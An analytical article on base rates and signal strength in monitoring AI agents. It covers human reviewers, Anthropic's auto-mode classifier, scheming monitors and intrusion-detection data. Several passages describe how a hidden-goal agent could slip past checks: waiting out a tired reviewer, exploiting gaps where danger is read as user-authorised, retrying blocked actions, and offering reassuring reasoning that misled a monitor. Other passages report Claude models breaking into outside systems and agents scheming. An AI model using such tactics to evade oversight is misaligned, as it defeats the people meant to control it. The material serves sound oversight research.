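Before any serious incident, an AI agent in ordinary use is usually stable and sets off many weak alerts. Massey and Wu's participants were most prone to overreact in this kind of setting. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction when signals are noisy and the environment is complex, and an agent's log is far more complex than the bins of balls used in such experiments.

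The chance of change may also be far lower than in these experiments, where the minimum was 1 percent per draw. In the earlier change-detection example, a reviewer who treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of change as 1 in 1,000 would be about nine times too suspicious after one flag. But that flag was slightly more informative than the most informative ball in the experiments. System neglect therefore predicts overreaction because change is rare and underreaction because the flag is strong, but it doesn't predict which effect is larger.

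A serious incident can create the opposite conditions. Suppose attackers have found instructions that reliably hijack an agent. More attacks are now likely, and an alert for the same instructions is strong evidence of another attack. The experiments suggest that reviewers would underreact to the next such alert, because they would treat it much as they did when attacks were rare.

This applies only to the judgement that the incident informs. Signals about whether the system is an adversary can stay as noisy after an incident like the PocketOS deletion as they were before it, and overreaction remains the more likely error on that question. Fear and public pressure may well also push people towards overreaction after a real incident, which experiments with coloured balls can't measure.

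### Weak alerts and strong ones

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied signal strength in a setting where the true state does not change. They showed 500 people single cards from one of two equally likely decks and asked how likely it was that the card came from each. By changing the mix of suits in the decks, they varied the card's likelihood ratio from 1.02, which is almost uninformative, to about 20.

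On a logarithmic scale, participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreaction to underreaction at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The fitted curve is:

perceived log likelihood ratio = 0.88 × (true log likelihood ratio)^0.76

The table compares this curve with the estimates from the ball experiments.

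| True likelihood ratio | Massey and Wu | Wang and colleagues | Augenblick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Augenblick and colleagues explain the effect by proposing that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but not how much it should change their beliefs, so they change them by a moderate amount. The effect was stronger in people whose answers were more erratic or who said they were less sure of them. The theory doesn't cover evidence whose direction is unclear, such as an odd command that could be either sabotage or a clever shortcut. People would probably react too little to such evidence.

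The pattern also held in more natural settings. Basketball fans gave early baskets about 1.6 times the weight they deserved as evidence of who would win, but gave baskets in the last quarter less than two-thirds of the weight they deserved. Augenblick and colleagues applied the movement test to betting on about 260,000 sporting events and to stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak evidence about it, but not when the outcome was near.

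A stream of weak alerts can therefore mislead a reviewer. Ten independent alerts that each multiply the odds by 1.1 should together multiply them by 2.6, but someone who followed the fitted curve after each alert would multiply them by 4.4. Presenting the alerts together may help, since participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength. The software should also multiply the likelihood ratios for the reviewer, because displaying them next to each alert is probably not enough. Massey and Wu's participants had the numbers in front of them and still misused them.

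How much people update also depends on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreacted to a signal when they judged the hidden state behind it but overreacted when they used the same information to forecast an outcome. The same alert might therefore lead a reviewer to update too little on whether a model has a hidden goal and too much on what the model will do next.

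### When the target is rare

Signs of change appeared all the time in the ball experiments, but a reviewer of AI agents may go for weeks without seeing a real attack. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images of baggage for forbidden items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1 percent of the images contained one as when 50 percent did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show this prevalence effect too. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

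Some of this is reasonable, because an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a target when targets are rare, so people should want more evidence before they call it one. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that false alarms usually fall along with correct detections. But if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, even a small chance of a target justifies a closer look. Searchers also seem to give up sooner when targets are rare, so they miss evidence they would otherwise have seen.

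People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In January 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reported that scattering known targets through the task, with feedback after each, reduced misses. However, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one. A developer could plant fake attacks among the actions that its reviewers check, but this might do little to help them catch kinds of attack that the developer hadn't thought to plant.

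When targets become rare, people can also start to see them where there are none. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 6 percent, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to see innocuous ones as unethical. The shift persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

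The errors may go in opposite directions because the tasks differ. Wolfe's participants searched for an object hidden among others, while Levari's judged one visible item at a time. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a 2025 study of how people spot cancerous blood cells, notes that telling people after each judgement whether they were right can also affect which error appears.

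The same reviewer could make both errors. He might skim past one malicious line in a long log, then treat a routine request for permission as overreach because real overreach has become rare. Reviewers may then flag as many actions as before even as models improve. A developer can check for this by mixing old cases into the queue every few months and seeing whether reviewers still give them the same verdicts.

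### Training that adds suspicion but not skill

*He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) examined whether training and experience help people detect lies. Neither improved accuracy, but both appeared to make people more likely to judge a suspect deceitful.

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe experiments in which some participants committed mock crimes and denied them in taped interviews. Observers could not reliably tell these suspects from truthful ones. Those trained in the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation, were less accurate and more confident than untrained observers. Experienced detectives were no more accurate than students, but they were more confident and more likely to accuse truthful suspects.

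These results separate a person's ability to tell two groups apart from the threshold at which they accuse someone. The two versions of the polygraph example differed only in the threshold. Suppose a reviewer flags 60 percent of harmful actions and 40 percent of harmless ones, so each flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If training lowers the threshold without improving the reviewer's ability, the rates might rise to 75 and 57 percent. The reviewer now catches more harmful actions, but each flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. That could be worthwhile if misses are very harmful, provided that whoever reads the flags knows they are now weaker evidence.

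A course that teaches reviewers the signs of a scheming AI could have the same effect. To find out, a developer should test reviewers on a mix of harmful and harmless logs before and after the course. If all the logs were harmful, reviewers who had only become more suspicious would still score higher. The interviews are closer to monitoring a strategic adversary than the other experiments in that the guilty suspects were trying to deceive. But the suspects were on tape and couldn't adapt to the people judging them.

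### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people approve an AI agent's actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. In a test environment, the testers worked with an agent that asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

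People blocked the command 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode's classifier, the automated check that replaces most permission requests, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a block from either the tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the pair would have stopped 89.6 percent of commands, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5 percent of those it missed. Adding a human check to an automated one helps less when both fail on the same cases, and the same is true of combining language models in a panel.

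Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate didn't change. This looks like the prevalence effect, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. But tiredness, habit or hurry would produce the same decline, and security analysts who face constant alerts have similar trouble. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to see it late, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than time spent working.

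Every test command was dangerous, so the experiment measured only misses, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. A fair comparison also needs the false positive rates of both the testers and the classifier on harmless commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making that product the default. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely, but real developers working on their own projects might do much better than the testers.

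Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. But if only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. They may, however, reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous.

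The dangerous command also did not come from an adversary. An agent with a hidden goal could disguise the command, or wait until its reviewer had approved 50 harmless requests. If the testers' results applied here, just waiting would cut the chance of a block from about 17 percent to about 5 percent. A developer could make this harder by asking people to approve only the few actions that could do serious damage, and by varying which reviewer sees them.

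## Controlled tests of AI monitors

The classifier that did much better than Anthropic's testers is auto mode's two-stage check. A fast filter is told to block an action if in doubt, and a slower stage reviews whatever the filter flags. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in auto mode by default, so many people now depend on this check.

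Anthropic measured their errors on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged later. It also tested them on 1,000 generated attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders. The last two rows of the table give the likelihood ratio of a flag and the probability that a flag is right if 1 action in 10,000 is overeager.

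| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag (overeager) | 11 | 207 |
| Probability that the flagged action is overeager | 0.1% | 2% |

The filter flags 93.4 percent of overeager actions and 8.5 percent of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an action is overeager by about 11. For the whole pipeline, the rates are 83 percent and 0.4 percent. The second stage confirms 89 percent of the overeager actions that reach it but only about 5 percent of the harmless ones, so its confirmation multiplies the odds by another 19. That is a large update from a second look at the same transcript, and it probably helps that the second stage reasons and the filter doesn't. However, the second stage also clears about one in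 nine of the overeager actions that the filter caught.

At the assumed base rate, 49 flags in 50 would still be false. Blocking is still right if the harm a correct block prevents is more than about 50 times the harm of a needless one, which usually requires only a retry. The base rate is a guess, and it is probably higher among the actions the classifier checks, because file reads and edits inside the project skip it. If the base rate were 1 in 1,000, about 17 percent of flags would be right.

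### What 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17 percent on 52 cases means 9 misses. The filter's 6.6 percent isn't a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over repeated runs. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. This range hardly affects how much a flag should raise suspicion, since the likelihood ratio stays between about 175 and 230. But a pass divides the odds of overreach by 12 if the miss rate is 8 percent, and by only 3 if it is 30 percent.

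The false positive rate has a larger effect on what a flag means. It is estimated from about 40 flags in 10,000 actions, and the uncertainty in that count alone allows a ratio between roughly 150 and 290. If a few of those 40 actions really were overeager, the ratio is higher still.

These ranges account only for random variation. Somebody noticed each of the 52 actions, so the set is probably missing subtler ones, and the classifier may do worse on those. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on the same 52 cases, which would tend to inflate its score.

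In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A strategic adversary might look for such gaps, which an overeager agent runs into only by accident, so the 83 percent detection rate in the ratio doesn't apply to it. If the classifier flagged only 4 percent of an adversary's harmful actions, a flag would multiply the odds by 10 instead of 207. If it flagged 0.4 percent, the same as for harmless actions, neither a flag nor a pass would change the odds. The generated data thefts are slightly closer to what an adversary would do, since many are disguised, but Anthropic doesn't describe them as adapted to the classifier.

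### Three denials in a row

Auto mode calls in the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If false denials were independent, a harmless agent with a 0.4% false-denial rate would get three in a row about once in 16 million actions (0.004³). In a session of 1,000 actions, it would average four false denials, and its chance of reaching twenty would be about 1 in 100 million.

False denials probably aren't independent. An agent that the classifier has wrongly blocked still has the same job, so its next attempt will often resemble the last. If half of these retries were also wrongly blocked, three false denials in a row would happen about once in 1,000 actions, or 16,000 times as often as if they were independent.

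Clustering also weakens the evidence from repeated denials. Three independent denials would multiply the odds of overreach by nearly 9 million, which raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 99.9 percent. But if harmless retries fail half the time and overeager ones 83 percent of the time, three denials multiply the odds by only about 570, and the probability reaches 5 percent. That is still more than enough to justify asking the user. When no user is present, the system ends the process instead, so a false alarm can leave the whole task unfinished.

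If the classifier's errors are independent, an agent trying to do something harmful has a 43 percent chance of getting at least one of its first three attempts through. That chance drops to 17 percent if the classifier always gives similar attempts the same answer.

The limit of twenty denials has a different weakness. Unlike in a cumulative-sum test, clean actions never offset denials. If 0.4 percent of a harmless agent's actions are wrongly denied, it reaches the limit after 5,000 actions on average. The rule therefore suits short sessions, and a developer who runs agents for days would need to let old denials expire.

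### How much to believe the suspect

In September 2026, Anthropic replayed transcripts from three of the incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, to see which monitors would have caught them. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1 percent of the actions of the model Claude Mythos 5 when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed.

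A reassuring statement from a suspect deserves little weight because almost any suspect would make it. A harmless agent in a real simulation would write that it is in a simulation, but so would a reckless agent that has convinced itself it is in one, or an adversary that knows someone is reading. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, yet in this case the monitor's flag rate fell about fiftyfold.

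Admissions are different because few harmless agents write that they have just damaged a real company's systems. If 30 percent of harmful sessions and 0.5 percent of harmless ones contained such an admission, its presence would multiply the odds of harm by 60, while its absence would reduce them by only about 30 percent. A monitor can therefore take an admission seriously without treating the lack of one as a sign that the session is harmless.

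Another incident shows that a monitor may miss an attack if it doesn't read the model's reasoning. The same monitor caught an attack by an internal research model, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the user's messages, the model's commands or their results, and Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to detect from those alone.

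One way to handle both admissions and reassuring stories in an AI's reasoning is to score each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and act on the higher score. An admission could then still raise the score, but a reassuring story couldn't lower it below the score for the actions alone. The drawback is more false alarms, at a rate up to the sum of the false alarm rates of the two scores.

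Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the outputs of its tools, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages, and that version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A user's request is better evidence of innocence than an agent's explanation because the agent doesn't write the request.

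The increase from 1 to 50 percent doesn't prove that the monitor got better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones, because both figures come from a harmful session. Many of the same commands are legitimate in a genuine hacking exercise, and a monitor that can't read the reasoning might flag harmless exercises half the time too. The flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 1. Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitor flags harmless exercises with the reasoning removed.

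In the replay, the catch rate also depended heavily on the setting. Auto mode would have denied 66 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of those of Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the third incident, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the internal research model's session may have looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. If denials were independent, a 7 percent rate would produce three in a row only about once in 3,000 actions, but it would produce twenty in total after about 290. In a slow case like this one, the limit on total denials would therefore probably bring in a person first.

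### Ranking and calibration

A monitor's scores can be good in two separate ways. They can rank cases well, which is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, as on the polygraph committee's scale. The scores can also be well calibrated, which means they match how often cases prove harmful.

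A monitor can be well calibrated but rank actions poorly, or rank them well but be poorly calibrated. If it gives every action the base rate, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer choose which actions to check. Halving all of a calibrated monitor's scores leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the scores too low. *HalluScan* (2026) compared methods for detecting false statements by language models. The best-calibrated method had an average calibration error of about 8 percentage points, but its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

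A good ranking is enough for a developer that only has time to review 100 transcripts a day. A developer needs calibrated scores if it carries its suspicion over from one alert to the next, or if it blocks actions when the probability of harm passes a threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be.

AUROC can mislead even about ranking. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves that AUROC gives equal weight to a monitor's performance when people review 5 percent of cases and when they review 80 percent, though hardly anyone can review 80 percent. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) adds that two models with the same AUROC can have very different thresholds, so one may raise many more false alarms than the other.

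Coarse scores can also prevent a monitor from meeting a limit on false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a monitor gives its highest score to 3 percent of harmless transcripts, any threshold that flags something will flag at least 3 percent of them, so a developer that can tolerate only 1 percent can't use the monitor. In tests of warnings about failing agents, *PrefixGuard* (2026) allowed a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and 25 of 48 runs raised no alert on any test case because too many successful sessions had shared the highest risk score.

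Precision on a test set means little unless the test has a realistic base rate of bad cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) recalculates its monitors' precision as if 8 percent of cases were bad. That is more realistic than the usual 50 percent, but still 800 times the rate assumed above for overeager actions.

### Tests on simulated schemers

Real examples of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate, are too rare to train a monitor on. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) had language models invent 2,000 agent transcripts, half of them with scheming. The researchers used these transcripts to choose among 45 combinations of monitor model and instructions. The monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, and gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 10. At low false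 positive rates, these scores worked much better than yes-or-no answers.

They then tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments, with tasks ranging from extracting error logs to scheduling meetings. In half of the transcripts, the agent had secret instructions to do something plainly harmful, such as forwarding private emails, and a program had confirmed that it succeeded. The best monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866 on a version of AUROC that averages the catch rate over false positive rates below 20 percent. Guessing would score 0.1.

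The monitors' skill therefore carried over from invented transcripts to more realistic ones. Further tuning mostly left the results unchanged or made them worse, because the monitors started to learn quirks of the invented data. The new setting doesn't seem to explain the remaining errors, because a monitor tuned on 1,000 transcripts from the test environments scored 0.81. However, Storf and colleagues tuned that monitor only lightly.

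The average catch rate of 86 percent comes from a range of false positive rates that allows many false alarms. If a monitor caught 86 percent of scheming while flagging 10 percent of harmless sessions, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 8.6, which is lower than that of auto mode's fast filter. The agents were also following instructions, and an agent with its own hidden goal might behave differently.

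The test also doesn't show whether a monitor can make the hardest distinction, between an adversary and an overeager agent, because its harmless agents had no secret task and its harmful ones did something egregious. Storf and colleagues found that their monitors commonly missed scheming disguised as helpful overreach.

### Noticing an attack and scoring it

*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) tested whether adding notes to the transcripts helps cheap monitors. Ordinary programs produce the notes by tracing which earlier steps created each file, scanning for passwords and other security-sensitive patterns, and comparing each action with a list of what the task allows. The test used 1,037 hard-to-detect attacks and 620 harmless transcripts, with each monitor's threshold set to flag 5 percent of the harmless ones.

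The notes improved the AUROC of all six monitors, with the largest gain, 0.21, for the weakest, and five of the six caught more attacks. With the notes, the best monitor caught 52 percent of attacks, so its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 10. Ben-Levi and colleagues developed and tested the method in the same kind of environment, system administration, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to other work.

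They also had another language model sort 1,200 failures that occurred without the notes by cause. In 52 percent, the monitor missed the harmful action entirely. In 23 percent, it described the harm in full but accepted an innocent explanation, much like the monitor that believed Claude Mythos 5. In another 23 percent, it identified the attack but gave it too low a score, and in 3 percent it identified only part of the attack. The notes greatly reduced the first kind of failure, leaving the second and third as the main problems.

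Ben-Levi and colleagues use "calibration failure" for cases where a monitor recognises an attack but scores it too low. These low scores also damage the ranking, because they put the attack below some harmless transcripts. Averaging several scores of the same evidence helps a little by reducing random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake the monitor makes every time. For one monitor, AUROC rose from 0.81 with one score to 0.86 with three, and more scores didn't improve it further.

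AI control experiments test safeguards under the assumption that the model is an adversary. Ben-Levi and colleagues note that these experiments suggest monitors do worse against more capable and strategic opponents.

### Language models and base rates

*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as humans did, and older work which found that stating the problem in whole numbers of cases reduces the error. Newer results are more favourable. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the two models it tested used base rates fairly accurately when asked to reason. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models in simulated courtroom persuasion roughly followed Bayes' rule, but deviated from it in predictable ways even when the prompt told them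 to follow it.

A model can also overweight a base rate. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and varied the stated share of AI texts. If that share falls from 50 to 10 percent, the odds that a given text is by an AI should fall ninefold. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, changed their odds too little, while most models further trained as assistants changed theirs too much.

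This result may not carry over to monitoring, because judging authorship is very different from judging an agent's actions, and these models were bad at judging authorship. However, monitors are normally assistants of this second kind. If they overreact to base rates in the same way, a monitor whose instructions say that attacks are extremely rare might let through more attacks than it should. A monitor whose instructions don't mention base rates has to guess them, and if its developer chose those instructions using transcripts that were half scheming, its threshold may suit a setting where scheming is common.

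### Keeping the prior separate from the evidence

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the base rate out of the language model. *Belief at Risk* (2026) describes such a system for judging the risk from AI agents. An ordinary program keeps the current probabilities and adjusts them at each step for the chance that conditions have changed, as in Shiryaev's rule. A language model separately assesses the new evidence, and the program combines that assessment with the adjusted probabilities.

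Because the language model may be poorly calibrated, the system also has a trust setting that ranges from 0, which ignores the model's assessment, to 1, which uses it in full. In the usual version of such a rule, a setting of 0.5 takes the square root of the likelihood ratio, so evidence that would otherwise multiply the odds by 100 multiplies them by 10. A developer who later learned the truth about past cases could choose the setting by checking how accurate the model's assessments had been.

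*Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a monitor that first judges the transcript as a whole and then adds likelihood ratios for its most important passages. On 41 tasks that gave agents a hidden second goal, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.91 and a catch rate of 74 percent at a false positive rate of 5 percent. The result also held with a freely available monitor model, but this does not show that it would hold for a new kind of work.

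The monitor gets those ratios by estimating how likely a misaligned agent would be to produce each passage, and how likely a harmless one would be. These estimates are closer to what Bayes' rule requires than a single suspicion score, which mixes the evidence with the model's own prior. But as with repeated polygraph tests, adding up the ratios is correct only if the passages are independent, and passages from the same session often aren't.

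The monitor also starts from even odds, which doesn't affect its ranking. But a developer would have to apply Elkan's correction for the base rate before using its scores as probabilities for a rare target.

### Warning a monitor about adversaries

Telling a monitor that it may face an adversary could help it distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones, or just make it flag more of both. AUROC can separate these effects because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Ben-Levi and colleagues gave three of their monitors descriptions of how the agent might try to deceive them, in a neutral, measured or sceptical tone. Each cell in the table shows the AUROC, then the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

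| Warning | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68, 18% | 0.81, 51% | 0.81, 43% |
| Neutral | 0.72, 31% | 0.81, 47% | 0.82, 42% |
| Measured | 0.73, 16% | 0.85, 58% | 0.85, 54% |
| Sceptical | 0.71, 14% | 0.85, 56% | 0.84, 60% |

AUROC never fell and usually rose, so the warnings seem to have improved discrimination a little. But the evidence is thin because the comparison used only 200 harmful and 200 harmless transcripts, so each 5 percent threshold depends on about ten harmless ones. The weakest monitor also caught fewer attacks with the two stronger warnings than with no warning.

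These warnings gave the monitor something specific to look for. A general reminder of the stakes seems to change only the monitor's threshold for flagging. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 435 pieces of code with security flaws and 435 harmless counterparts. Some prompts included a warning that a missed flaw could lead to a serious breach, and others included a reminder that correctly clearing safe code prevents delays. GPT-5.2 caught 21 percentage points more of the flaws with the alarming prompt than with the reassuring one, but it also flagged 22 points more of the harmless code.

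Most of that gap came from the reassuring prompt. On average, the eight models caught about as many flaws with the alarming prompt as with a neutral one, but 25 points fewer with the reassuring prompt. Developers should therefore be careful about telling a monitor that false alarms are annoying.

The models were also poor at detecting flaws, which limited how much a warning could help. When Shahriar and colleagues varied the description of the code's author, precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 on a set in which half the code was flawed, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.2. Models often changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the flaw.

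A lower threshold can still be worthwhile if attacks have become more common or more harmful. But a warning that appears in every prompt provides no evidence about any particular case.

Monitors can become more suspicious of an answer that comes with a detailed account of how it was checked, even when nobody warns them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements, using reviews that exposed every wrong answer. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how carefully the assistant had checked them. The monitors caught at least 99 percent of wrong recommendations with or without such an account, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39 percent without an account to 60 percent with one.

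This looks like the opposite of the replay, in which a model's reasoning made the monitor too trusting. One likely reason is that these monitors could check the account against the reviews. Many of the false rejections occurred because the monitors could not tell which restaurant a review described, and labelling the reviews reduced the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. The two Claude models changed much less than the three open-weight ones.

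Chen and colleagues calculate that, when half of all answers are wrong, the added suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 1 answer in 1,000 were wrong, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful. The monitors' confidence was not a reliable way to filter out false alarms. The most suspicious model, from the Qwen family, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected correct answers and 94.9 when it accepted them.

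## Operating data from fraud and intrusion detection

In a controlled test, the developer decides how many cases are harmful and knows which ones they are. Companies that protect computer networks and card payments have worked without that knowledge for decades. They search huge streams of mostly harmless events for opponents who hide, and they learn how monitors that did well in tests perform in service.

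### Two hostile records in 100,000

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. Each day the network produces a million log records and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the monitor has to judge 100,000 events a day, 2 of them hostile.

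| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms if the detector misses nothing | Real alarms if it misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

This is the same base-rate calculation as in the polygraph example. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two in three alarms to be real. The detection rate matters much less. At that false positive rate, catching every intrusion instead of 70 percent of them raises the share of real alarms only from 58 to 67 percent.

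The network has one security officer, who could in principle look into 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring well before the count got that high. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, though nobody had yet run such studies in computer security. Several detectors tested by then had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this network. A few came close to the required rate, but in the largest test the detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them.

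The target also depends on what counts as one case. False flags add up over a long session, so a developer that reviews whole sessions needs a much lower rate of false flags per action than one that only blocks single actions and lets the agent retry.

### Twenty years later

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, examined whether detectors that look for unusual behaviour had improved since Axelsson's article and found that most still flagged about 1 in 100 harmless cases. The rare exception flagged 1 in 1,000. Erbacher then applied a typical false-alarm rate of 0.37 percent to a university network that received 2.5 terabytes of data a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. At that rate, a detector would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 an hour, so the university would need about 37,000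 analysts on every shift.

No university would run a detector that way. The calculation treats each packet as a separate alarm, while real tools group packets from the same connection, and Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is smaller for detectors that judge whole connections. The review drew mostly on papers from around 2017 and wasn't a complete survey. Still, the calculation shows why a false positive rate means little without the number of cases it applies to.

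Erbacher also found that researchers used "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some meant the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, others meant the share of flags that are wrong, and a few meant the share of attacks that the detector misses. In Axelsson's network, a rate of 5 percent would mean 5,000 false alarms a day under the first definition, but only about one every ten days under the second. The false alarm rates of two AI monitors are therefore comparable only if both developers used the same definition.

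*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector for commands in which an attacker misuses programs that come with Windows. This is fairly similar to an AI agent misusing its ordinary tools. The detector averaged 99.4 percent accuracy in testing. It also flagged all 83 malicious commands in a trial where Windows Defender caught 8, although some of the 83 came from its training data. When Stamp ran the detector on live commands from many computers, it produced far more false positives than expected.

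This was already predictable from the test results. Stamp had used synthetic examples to balance the numbers of malicious and harmless commands. If the test sets were balanced too, the reported precision of 99.8 percent corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.24 percent. At that rate, precision would fall to about 0.4 percent in a stream where 1 command in 100,000 is malicious. Stamp recommended that such a detector not raise alerts directly, or at least that its alerts pass through another filter.

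### What the alerts turn out to be

Large organisations send their alerts to a security operations centre, a team that decides which ones to investigate. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts from the team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent were connected to a successful attack. At least 27 percent came from attacks that failed, and 49 percent were "benign triggers", in which the detection rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation.

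The precision of these alerts therefore depends on what counts as a true positive. It is 0.01 percent if only successful attacks count, at least 27 percent if any attack counts, and about 76 percent if anything the rule describes counts.

The 0.01 percent figure looks better than it should because it counts alerts rather than attacks. Only 11 attacks succeeded in the period, or one for every 10 million alerts. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server at the centre and used it to scan other computers and guess passwords. This one attack set off about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 were for the same kind of login attempt. All but one of the 1,100 concerned the hijacked server, so they were mostly evidence of what the attacker did after getting in. An analyst who treated them as 1,100 independent pieces of evidence would have been right that there was an attack, but far too certain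 of it.

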